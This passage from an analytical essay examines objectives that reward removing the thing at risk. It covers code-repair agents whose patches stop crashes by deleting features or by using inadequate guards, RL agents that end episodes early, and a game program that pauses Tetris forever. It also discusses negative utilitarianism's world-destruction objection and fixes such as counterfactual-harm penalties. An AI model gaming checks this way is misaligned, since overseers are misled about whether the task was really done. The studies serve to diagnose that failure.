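On average, 83.1% of the 11 agents' patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. Checking only the original crash therefore inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 and misranks some agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the original crashes and solved 42.3% of the tasks, while OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped only 77.9% but solved 44.1%.

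These solve rates probably understate how well the agents do on ordinary bugs. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose real cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, because agents tend to patch the place where the program crashed.

Some of the failed patches were deletions. One agent, Buttercup, had to fix an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic. Buttercup deleted the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. The program stopped crashing because it no longer ran the dangerous operations, but it also lost the feature. Shen and colleagues point out that deletion can be the right fix. In a *double free*, a program releases the same memory twice, and deleting the second release is a proper repair.

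Shen and colleagues give no figure for how often agents deleted code, but their other counts suggest an upper limit for one agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later stage. Of these, 41 were incomplete local checks that other inputs could get around, such as a test for an oversized value just before the line that crashed. Another 18 failed only because the program's output was wrong, which the paper attributes to repairs in the wrong place or conditions that rejected valid inputs. If each patch belongs to one main category, at most 22 of the 81 were deletions, and the true number may be far lower.

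The typical bad patch has changed since 2015. GenProg's plausible patches were almost all deletions, whereas a current agent more often leaves the function in place but guards it inadequately. The figures are not directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues counted deletions among all plausible patches, right or wrong, and the defects were different. They still show that a program can crash rarely even though a function has been removed or is still dangerous.

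Judges of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for fully automatic systems that find and patch security flaws, also had to deal with patches that passed tests but were incorrect. For *SoK*, a review of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave its 63 planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, and had two experts check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts found 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be incorrect. Among the competitors with high accuracy, the comparable share was 16% to 21%. These agents ran on models available during the 2025 competition, so the figures do not describe the newest models.

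Most of the causes that Zhang and colleagues list do not involve deletion. Some agents treated the symptom, for example by capping the number of repetitions in a loop instead of fixing what made it endless. Others fixed one path to the flaw and left another open, or did not know enough about the relevant network protocol or file format. One patch changed how an image library converts colours and produced wrong colours at the edges. Another caused a memory leak by removing a command that frees memory, which is the listed example most similar to GenProg's deletions. Several of the planted flaws were backdoors, code that did not belong in the program, so deleting them was the correct repair.

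A repair agent can also remove part of what a program does without deleting any code. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through the output or decisions of a language model built into the software. They tested five repair tools, each with four models. Depending on the tool, 11.3% to 24.8% of the failed repairs blocked the attack but broke harmless uses of the program.

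In one case, an attacker could get a language model to write a database command, beginning with the word "attach", that creates files anywhere on the machine. The repair agent's patch rejected queries containing dangerous keywords such as "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries that used a column with that name. The developers' own patch made the database block the dangerous operation itself and still allowed ordinary reading. The agent's patch lowered the risk by removing a small part of the database's legitimate use.

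More of the failed repairs, between 27.1% and 44.4%, kept the program working but left it open to at least one form of the attack. So agents do not have a general preference for removal. Ma and colleagues describe the difficulty as meeting two requirements at once.

Checking that a program still behaves normally catches many of these patches, and requiring an agent to preserve behaviour is one of the general remedies for removal. Such a check is harder to apply outside a benchmark. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program's outputs with those of a correct version they had repaired by hand, but nobody has such a version when a flaw is new. They suggest comparing with the unrepaired program instead, although that would also penalise a patch for changing behaviour that ought to change. Even among the Codex patches that passed all their checks, manual review found that 7.1% left the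 cause partly unfixed.

### Agents that end the episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent can avoid further penalties by removing itself from the task. Training is usually divided into *episodes*, separate attempts at the task that end at a goal, a failure or a time limit. The agent receives no more rewards after an episode ends, so if the remaining rewards would be mostly negative, it can get a higher total by ending the episode early.

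Alexander Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, describes such an agent in his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). A colleague of his was training it to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent went out of bounds, and the colleague had set no penalty for this. Negative rewards were plentiful and the positive reward was hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave the room as fast as it could, a policy Irpan calls suicidal.

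He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how the rewards produce this behaviour. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal is 40 steps away by the best route and the edge of the room is 3 steps away. Without discounting, the total reward is 100 − 40 = 60 for the best route and −3 for walking out, so an agent that knew the way would go to the goal.

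Suppose an agent that has just started training does not know the route to the goal. It reaches the goal by chance in one episode out of fifty, after 100 steps on average, and wanders for the full 200 steps in the others. The successful episodes score zero, because the step penalties cancel the reward for reaching the goal, and the average over all episodes is −196. Leaving scores −3. The agent is therefore likely to settle on leaving long before it has learned the route, and once it leaves every time, it stops gathering the experience it needs to learn the route.

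With these numbers, leaving is not the best policy, but an agent can get stuck on it while learning. If the reward for reaching the goal were only 30, the best route would be worth −10, and leaving would be the best policy even for an agent with perfect knowledge. Leaving would then be a degenerate optimum, with the same structure as the theorem about agents with only negative rewards. More training could get an agent unstuck in the first case, but in the second it would only reinforce leaving.

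To work during early training, a penalty for leaving would have to exceed 193, nearly twice the reward for reaching the goal. With a smaller penalty, the wandering agent still scores higher by leaving.

A game can also offer a way to stop the losses without ending the episode. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. It uses a recording of human play to work out which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise as a player does well, then searches for button presses that raise them. The program played Tetris badly, and just before the blocks reached the top of the screen, it paused the game and left it paused. It used a search over possible moves, not reinforcement learning, but the incentive was the same, because continuing to play could only make the numbers worse.

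Both cases are single anecdotes mentioned in passing. They confirm that systems in use have minimised a risk by removing the thing at risk, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

### Woodpeckers and pine trees

People respond to this kind of incentive too, and economists have measured one case. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the south-eastern United States. In the 1980s, when the bird was listed as endangered, the Endangered Species Act made it illegal to kill it or damage its habitat, so a landowner whose pines attracted woodpeckers could lose the right to cut them. An owner could avoid the restriction by cutting the pines before they were old enough for the birds.

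In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) tested whether landowners destroyed potential habitat to avoid the law, using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the timber, and the younger the trees were when cut. Lueck and Michael conclude that some owners did destroy potential habitat for this reason. Their evidence is observational, so it depends on how well they accounted for other differences between plots near the birds and plots further away.

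This case fits the conditions for removal from the previous section fairly well. The owner decides whether old pines will exist on the land. The law penalises damage to habitat that woodpeckers use, but not the cutting of trees before they become such habitat. Keeping the trees always carries some risk that the birds will arrive. Removal does cost the owner money, because young timber usually sells for less than old timber, so the owner gains by cutting early only if that loss is smaller than the expected cost of the restrictions. This would explain why the effect was larger closer to the birds, since a nearby colony makes their arrival more likely.

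The match is weaker in the objective. GenProg's designers chose its score and wanted working programs, so a deletion defeated their purpose. The landowners wanted income, and early cutting served that aim. It defeated the purpose of the legislators, who had not chosen the owners' objective and could only attach penalties to it. The owners also removed something different from what the law counts. They made sure there would be no woodpeckers on their land to protect, without killing any, which would have been a crime.

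## The same argument in ethics: ending suffering by ending life

A moral theory can have the same structure as the breakage log. *Negative utilitarianism*, in its strict form, is the view that people ought to minimise suffering and that nothing else matters morally. If the harm to each person is that person's suffering, the theory ranks acts by the risk measure R, and a world with nobody in it scores zero. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the theory is wrong to give an empty world that score.

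In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) defines negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right exactly when no other available act would lead to a smaller total of negative well-being. Under traditional, or classical, utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would lead to a higher total of positive minus negative well-being. Both theories are forms of *consequentialism*, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results.

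### Smart's ruler

The best-known objection comes from R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to the philosopher Karl Popper. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler leaves it alone, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die of natural causes. The argument can be set out in six steps:

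1. An act is right only if no available alternative leaves less suffering.
2. The ruler can kill everyone painlessly, and no suffering would follow.
3. Every alternative leaves some suffering.
4. So the only right act is to kill everyone.
5. But killing everyone would be wicked.
6. So the principle in step 1 is false.

Step 3 matters for the same reason imperfect padding mattered in the jar example. If the ruler could give everybody a life without suffering, sparing them would reduce suffering as much as killing them.

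Smart also applies negative utilitarianism to individual deaths. Painless murder would be "a benefit to the victim", and mourning out of sympathy for the dead would be irrational. If unregulated killing threatened social order, the state could issue licences for it. The killing would not have to be painless, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed with a stiletto. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem before Smart, in 1955, against his own theory that no good can counterbalance certain evils.

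Popper's own claims were more limited. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical, and that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Suffering appeals directly for help, he wrote, while there is no similar call to make a man happier who is already doing well. But he was writing about governments. He wanted them to fight poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. In a passage that appears in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he leaves the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought misery a clearer target for policy than happiness, and easier to agree on. He also feared that rulers pursuing perfect happiness would impose their own values and use that goal to excuse present suffering.

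Popper set the reduction of suffering beside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart admits that these might condemn the ruler, but argues that they are not basic principles. In his view, people should resist even a benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen once the weapon has killed everyone. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that he supposed Smart's conclusion would follow if reducing suffering were the criterion of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, one of three. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed with Popper on this point in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), arguing that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in that sense.

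The objection therefore applies to a theory that Popper did not hold. Ord believes that no mainstream philosopher has ever held it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this and cites several academics with similar views, including J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian".

### Letting happiness count

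A negative utilitarian can try to avoid this conclusion by giving happiness some weight. Ord distinguishes four versions of the theory, which have different implications for Smart's ruler.

| Version | How happiness counts | Must the ruler use the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all | Yes, if any suffering lies ahead |
| Lexical | It counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | Yes, if any suffering lies ahead |
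| Lexical threshold | No amount outweighs suffering beyond a certain point | Yes, if the suffering ahead passes that point |
| Weak | It can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more | Only if the weighted suffering exceeds the happiness |

The lexical version does not protect the ruler's subjects. Ord notes that even in a paradise, it would require destroying nearly all happiness to spare one person the prick of a rose thorn.

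A threshold solves the problem of the thorn, but the suffering in the actual world may be well above it. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh the pain and despair that occur every second of every day. If Pearce is right, the ruler must still fire the weapon.

Ord also argues that any such threshold requires a strange jump. He imagines a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which neighbouring pains differ by a barely detectable amount. If there are 1,000 steps and each pain is 2% worse than the one below it, the agony is about 400 million times as bad as the pinprick. That ratio is finite, so enough happiness could outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold has to say that a barely noticeable increase somewhere in the series makes the pain infinitely worse, or put a similar jump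 in the number of sufferers or in the value of happiness. Ord finds all of these jumps unintuitive, although he can imagine someone accepting one.

The weak version spares people whose lives are happy enough. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a future with 100 units of happiness and 8 of suffering is worth 20, and the ruler should let people live. With 12 units of suffering it is worth −20, and the ruler should end their lives, even though they would have had far more happiness than suffering.

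Ord doubts that the weighting makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. He thinks a weak negative utilitarian could compare them only by how much each contributes to a person's well-being. But then some bargains that benefit everybody would be wrong under the theory. Suppose all of us want to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness. Each of us would be better off by 5, yet any weight above 2 on suffering makes the bargain wrong.

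In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) also examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none a satisfactory basis for benevolence. He considers two preference-based views more promising, though not fundamentally different from classical utilitarianism. Matti Häyry has proposed a reform in a similar direction. According to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, it adds autonomy and respect for preferences to the things that count.

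Most people want to go on living, so killing them frustrates a preference even if they feel nothing. But Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist have pointed out that if the aim is still only to minimise frustrated preferences, killing everyone could remain the lesser evil, given all the preferences that would go unsatisfied if the world continued.

### What a painless death takes away

According to the *deprivation account*, death is bad for a person because it deprives her of good things she would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel defended this idea in his 1970 essay "Death" against the ancient Epicurean argument that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once it comes. To measure the loss, we compare the life she would have had with the shorter life she gets. If the years ahead held 70 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, dying now deprives her of a net 50, however painless the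 death is. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, and so would see her death as a gain of 20.

Smart gives a similar explanation of why the ruler's act is wicked. He suggests that a utilitarian could point to the happiness that many of the victims would have gone on to enjoy. Ord illustrates the contrast with the death of one's own mother. On the strict view, her death is roughly as good as ending all her suffering and letting her live out her life in constant bliss.

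A negative utilitarian who adopts the deprivation account must change the rest of the theory, because counting lost happiness as a harm means giving weight to happiness. The account also has limits. It implies that death benefits someone whose future would hold more suffering than happiness. It does not obviously cover people who would have been born later, since it is hard to say who has been deprived if they never exist. In a footnote, Smart wonders whether it might be wrong to deprive the unborn of conscious experience, though he thinks the metaphysics of this feeling is odd.

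Knutsson rejects the assumption that there are positive goods to lose. He reports that he has never detected an above-neutral experience of his own, and that even major accomplishments have mainly brought him relief. If nobody has positive well-being, death cannot deprive anybody of it. Ord calls it "crazy" to hold that happiness contributes nothing to what is good for someone. Knutsson thinks the disagreement is about which experiences deserve the label "positive", and he does not rest his case on other people having misread their own experiences. He is unsure what more can be said. This is little support for a claim about everyone's well-being, but the deprivation account cannot refute that claim without assuming that some experiences are good.

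### Rules against killing, and the risks of trying

A *side constraint* forbids a kind of act regardless of its results. Socrethics, a site on suffering-focused ethics, describes philosophers who add human rights to negative utilitarianism as side constraints because they worry about the theory's totalitarian potential. If the ruler's subjects have a right to life, the ruler may not use the weapon, no matter how much suffering that would prevent.

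This blocks Smart's conclusion, but the theory is then no longer purely consequentialist. The constraint also leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly and the ruler could deflect it. Letting it hit is not obviously killing, so the constraint may not apply, and the aim of minimising suffering then gives the ruler a reason to do nothing. A ban on killing others would also not rule out every way of emptying the world. Knutsson notes that David Heyd's version of the objection mentions only collective suicide and abstaining from having children.

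Another reply is that any real attempt to destroy the world would increase suffering. Knutsson thinks a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and no people left to help them. Sentient beings could also evolve again. J. J. C. Smart replied to this last point that the destroyer might still have secured hundreds of millions of years without pain. Extinction would also stop humans from spreading suffering to other planets. Knutsson does not try to settle how these considerations balance.

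A more general reason for restraint is that people with other values would oppose an attempt, and a negative utilitarian can probably achieve more by cooperating with them. But Smart stipulated a weapon that works, so practical difficulties don't refute the claim that a ruler who had such a weapon ought to use it.

Some utilitarians also argue that people get better results by developing a firm disposition against killing than by calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory because killing everyone could still be the right act by the theory's own criterion, even if good people would never do it. He adds that if so much well-being were at stake, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president, to be ready to make an exception.

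### Killing and replacing everyone

Knutsson's main reply is that classical utilitarianism faces a parallel objection, which he takes from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who discussed it in 1984. Classical utilitarianism would permit someone to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with equally happy people, and would require it if the replacements were slightly better off in total.

Classical utilitarianism can even require killing everyone when negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose the present population and its descendants would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a much larger replacement population would have 180 units of happiness and 90 of suffering. Killing and replacing everyone raises total happiness minus suffering from 60 to 90, so a classical utilitarian must do it. It also raises suffering from 40 to 90, so a negative utilitarian must not.

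A classical utilitarian might answer that replacement cases like this are rarer or more far-fetched than cases of plain extinction. Knutsson replies that nobody has said how to count the possible cases. He also doubts that replacement is less realistic, because he thinks artificial intelligence is one of the more feasible causes of human extinction and could also create many new sentient beings.

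He goes further and argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to produce happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. Neither is very close to the ruler's case, because the animal has little good life left to lose and the attacker is a threat, while most of the ruler's subjects are neither suffering badly nor threatening anyone.

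The parallel is sound, and it weakens Smart's objection as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. It doesn't make the ruler's act acceptable, and a critic who thinks both theories permit too much killing can use both objections. The parallel also shows that Smart's preferred repair, counting happiness, gives a utilitarian a reason to keep the total high but no reason to keep these particular people alive if others would add more to it.

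### An empty world without the violence

Some people who believe that only suffering matters accept that nothing could improve a world with nobody in it, because they think such a world contains no problems. They add that a populated world without suffering would be equally good, and that it is the better goal to work towards because far more people share it.

One way to test whether the opposite intuition is only an attachment to the way things are is to reverse the case. Suppose the world were already empty, and someone could create a population whose lives would include the same suffering that the ruler could prevent. For a consequentialist who looks only at experiences from that moment on, creating these lives has the same outcome as sparing existing ones, so anyone who would refuse to create them should not object to the empty world. But the reversed case leaves out the loss of a future,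 which is central to the deprivation account. The ruler's subjects would each lose a future if they were killed, but nobody loses one if these people are never created.

People who think an empty world would be no worse than ours still reject violence. If their reasons are only practical, such as the danger of failure or the value of cooperation, these people have to accept that the ruler in Smart's example should use the weapon, because those reasons disappear when success is certain. But they can still condemn the ruler if they believe in a right not to be killed, without changing their view of the empty world.

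Smart and Ord, by contrast, think the ranking itself is wrong. A measure that ranks an empty world above a thriving one has left out something of value, and its ranking would be just as wrong if everyone died painlessly by accident. Someone who agrees with them has to change what the measure counts, while someone who accepts the ranking can keep the measure but needs a separate reason why a better outcome does not entitle anyone to bring it about.

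## Changing the measure so that removal counts

An owner who wants to keep the jars can change the breakage log so that an empty shelf no longer scores best. Four possible changes are a fixed list of jars, a reward for each jar that survives, a required minimum, and a penalty for making things worse than they would have been. Each can make padding score better than the crusher, but each also creates a new shortcut.

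### A fixed list

The simplest repair is to write down the ten jars on the first day, call the list S₀, and treat a missing jar as a broken one:

R = E[Σ hᵢ], with the sum running over every i in S₀, and hᵢ = 1 if jar i is broken or gone.

Crushing all ten jars now carries a penalty of 10. The penalty for padding the shelf is still 0.5, so the robot pads it. Every other way of getting rid of the jars also carries a penalty of 10, which makes this change better than banning the crusher.

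Now suppose the house has a vault where nothing can fall. A jar sealed inside is neither broken nor gone, so sealing all ten scores zero and beats padding. Opening the vault brings back a little risk, so the robot does best to keep it shut for ever. The owner still has ten jars but can never use them. The formula has no term for use, so the robot can give up all use of the jars for a slightly lower risk. The owner could add "locked away" to the list of harms, but then the robot might leave the vault open and brick up the room around it.

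A fixed list also goes out of date. A jar that arrives in March isn't on it, so the robot can crush that jar without raising its score, and has a reason to if the jar crowds the shelf. If the owner adds each new jar to the list, the robot has a reason to refuse deliveries, because every new padded jar adds 0.05 to the score.

A further difficulty with people is that everyone on the list eventually dies whatever the agent does. Over a long enough period, a measure that only records who is gone therefore gives good and bad policies the same score. The measure has to record how early each person died, and somebody has to decide how much a lost year is worth.

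### Paying for jars that survive

Another repair leaves the log alone and subtracts a payment c for each jar still intact at the end of the year. The robot then minimises

E[logged breakages] − c × E[jars intact].

Padding scores 0.5 − 9.5c and crushing scores 0, so padding is better when 9.5c exceeds 0.5, or when c is above about 0.053. More generally, keeping a jar with probability p of breaking is better than crushing it only if c is greater than p/(1 − p). A jar with an even chance of breaking needs a reward above 1, so a robot rewarded 0.5 per jar would still crush it.

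A yearly reward of 0.053 is enough for any planning horizon, because the reward recurs every year, as the risk does. The threshold for a one-off penalty rises with the horizon.

Rewarding the robot for surviving jars also gives it a reason to make more. A new padded jar improves the first year's score by 0.95c − 0.05, which is positive for any c above that same 0.053. A reward large enough to save the old jars therefore makes new ones worth having too, unless making them takes too many resources. If the resources for one jar count as much as 0.2 breakages, a robot planning for one year starts making jars when c passes about 0.26. Very small jars would probably take the fewest resources, and each would earn the same reward as a large one. The robot could also crush a fragile jar to make room for a sturdy one, much as classical utilitarianism permits killing people and replacing them with happier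 ones.

The owner could pay only for the ten original jars. The robot would then have no reason to make or replace jars, but it could put the originals in the vault and collect the full 10c without risk.

In reinforcement learning, a *survival bonus* is similar to this payment. It is a positive reward for every step an agent keeps going. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that some imitation-learning methods, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour, give such a bonus by accident. A second program, the discriminator, scores how closely each of the agent's moves resembles the expert's, and that score becomes the reward. In one common version, the reward can never be negative.

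Their example has a start, a middle and a goal, and the expert moves straight from one to the next. The first move gives a reward of about 0.3, the last about 0.477, and a step backwards close to nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the direct route totals about 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal collects about 1.06, more than the expert. Other versions give only negative rewards, and agents trained on them tend to end the episode early, like the one that ran out of the room. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first tendency "survival bias" and the second "termination bias".

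Kostrikov and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the state after an episode ends, which these methods implicitly value at zero. They instead let the discriminator learn a reward for that state from the expert's demonstrations. By analogy, the jar robot could learn the value of an empty shelf by watching a careful owner, and nobody would need to choose c. But the robot would still rely on the owner's example for the judgement that jars are worth keeping.

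### Requiring a minimum

The owner can also forbid the robot to keep fewer than m jars:

minimise E[logged breakages], subject to keeping at least m jars.

With the minimum m set at 10, the robot pads all ten jars. With m at 8, it crushes two undamaged jars and pads the rest, because that lowers expected breakages from 0.5 to 0.4. On the shelf with nine sturdy jars and one fragile one, the robot discards the fragile jar if the minimum is nine. The best-scoring policy keeps exactly the minimum number of jars and chooses those that are easiest to keep intact. Setting the minimum at ten prevents this, but it also stops the robot from throwing out a jar that leaks.

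Machine learning has a well-developed form of this constraint in *selective classification*, where a model may decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits the term to El-Yaniv and Wiener. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions: f gives an answer for a case x, and g(x) is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers describe its performance:

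- coverage = E[g(x)], the share of cases that the model answers;
- selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage, the average loss over those cases.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. A model that abstains on every case makes no errors, but its coverage (the share of cases it answers) is zero, so its selective risk is 0/0. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines selective risk only where coverage is above zero. Researchers commonly report the error rate at a stated coverage, or plot error rate against coverage, so that the results also show how much the model abstains.

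In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 scans, of which 800 are clear and 200 are blurred. Its error rate is 1% on the clear scans and 30% on the blurred ones. If it answers on every scan, the expected number of errors is 68, or 6.8%. If it abstains on the blurred scans, selective risk falls to 1% and coverage falls to 0.8. A minimum coverage of 0.9 requires it to answer on 100 of the blurred scans, which raises selective risk to about 4.2%.

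*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard problems, which are to minimise risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum, or to maximise coverage while keeping risk below a set maximum. The second can fail in the same way as a cap on breakages, because a maximum risk below 0.05 per jar rules out every padded jar. El-Yaniv and Wiener began with an even stricter standard, a "perfect" classifier that has the highest coverage possible at zero risk. Because every padded jar carries some risk, only an empty shelf would meet that standard.

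Abstaining is usually much milder than crushing. A blurred scan that the model declines can go to a radiologist, and models are often allowed to abstain so that hard cases reach a person. But selective risk leaves those cases out. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that it measures the danger of a "silent" failure in a prediction the system has accepted. If no radiologist is available, the patients with blurred scans go undiagnosed and the error rate stays at 1%. PATCHBENCH's requirement that a repaired program keep its normal behaviour is a minimum of the same kind, and it works only as far as the tests cover what users need.

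### Charging for counterfactual harm

The fourth repair compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues start from a standard account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a quantity by choosing a *default action* for comparison. In simplified notation, the expected harm of an action a is

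E[h] = E[max(0, U(default) − U(a))],

where U is how well things turn out for the person. The comparison runs case by case. If the default would have turned out better, the difference counts as harm, and if it would have turned out worse, the harm is zero. Gains for some people therefore cannot cancel losses for others.

"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at outcomes cannot tell them apart. But if the patients whom treatment 2 kills were otherwise typical, half of them would have survived untreated. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero.

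A harm-averse agent maximises

E[Y] − λE[h],

where Y is the outcome it cares about and λ sets how heavily harm counts. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent with λ at 0 therefore accepts an extra unit of harm for an extra unit of benefit. With λ at 3, it demands four units of benefit.

In the case of Alice's $80 investment, they compare the risk-averse assistant, which shrinks or cancels it, with two other agents:

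- An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.
- A harm-averse agent, with the investment left alone as its default, also multiplies by 20 if λ is below 11.93. Above that, it makes the $10 trade.

The harm-averse agent never cancels. The general formula for harm puts the expected harm of cancelling at about $51, since Alice forgoes every return above $80. The trade never harms her, because it leaves her $10 better off whatever the market does. An owner would want this behaviour from an agent that has an incentive to remove what is at risk. However, the threshold for λ is high, so harm aversion alone does not make an agent cautious. At a λ of 10, the agent still takes the twentyfold gamble because the expected gain is so large.

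In a more realistic test, the same paper uses a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the most effective dose, cutting the dose enough to lower the treatment effect by 2% lowers the expected harm by 90%.

For the jars, let the default be doing nothing. The result depends on which outcome Y the owner supplies.

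| Action | E[Y] if Y is jars intact | Harm | E[Y] if Y is minus logged breakages | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Pad the shelf | 9.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Crush all ten | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seal all ten in the vault | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Y is the number of intact jars, crushing harms an expected eight jars, those that would have survived the year. If Y comes from the breakage log, crushing harms none, because it never gives a jar a worse record in the log than leaving it on the shelf would. The robot then prefers the crusher to padding at every λ ≥ 0. Counterfactual harm leaves out any damage that the chosen outcome doesn't record. Even when Y counts intact jars, the robot still ranks the vault first.

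The table gives a range for padding because its harm depends on whether the jars that break on the padded shelf would also have broken on the bare one. No trial can settle this, because no jar spends the same year on both shelves. If all of them would have broken anyway, padding harms none, and a robot with no vault available pads at any λ. If whether a jar breaks on one shelf is independent of whether it would break on the other, some jars break that would have survived bare, and the expected harm is 10 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.4. Padding then scores 9.5 − 0.4λ against 8 for doing nothing, so the same robot leaves the shelf alone if λ is above 3.75.

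### Disputes over the definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, criticise the rule that doing the default action never counts as harm. They object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action does harm if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. Because they consider every available alternative, they find that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die although treatment 2 would have saved them, and that treatment 2 harms 20%.

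Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 does not harm those patients but only fails to benefit them as much as treatment 2 would have. They regard the default as part of the question, like the placebo in a drug trial, and say it need not be inaction. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it does harm compared with following the guidelines.

Both approaches can count a robot's inaction as harm. If the default action is padding, or the default utility is an intact jar, doing nothing harms at least the 1.5 jars that padding would have saved. But if the default utility is "no breakage in the log", a crushed jar meets it in full. Moving from a default action to a default utility removes the bias towards inaction, but the log still doesn't record crushed jars.

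A second criticism is that the probability of harm can rank treatments inconsistently. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three ways of handling tuberculosis. By the probability of harm, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet a doctor who started with no treatment and switched whenever the next option looked no more harmful than beneficial would end up giving weak antibiotics, which leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

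The cycle arises because their measure counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse they do, and because the standard of comparison changes at every step. Richens and colleagues' formula measures the size of each loss. With one fixed default, it also gives every action a single score, which rules out cycles. The criticism does apply if the default changes, as when each new treatment becomes the standard for judging the next.

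Sawant and Stensrud favour "interventionist" harm, which compares only the average outcomes of two actions. It needs no unobservable facts, but it cannot distinguish between the two treatments that both save 80%. It is enough for the jars, though, because crushing lowers the average number intact from 8 to 0 and padding raises it to 9.5. A robot that maximised intact jars would therefore pad, so replacing the log with intactness solves the crusher problem without subtracting harm.

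Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil make a related objection using Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose a rule credits each gun with the players who survive it but would have died by the other, and gives the safer gun half credit. If the outcomes are independent, the riskier gun scores 5/42 and the safer one 3/42, so the riskier gun ranks higher under the rule.

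Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when defined over everything that would have happened under each option. They also apply the same numbers to a bail decision, where a judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by imposing cash bail than to the rearrests it prevents. This defends the coherence of counterfactual objectives, but coherence doesn't rule out bad choices, such as a robot preferring the crusher because of a bad log.

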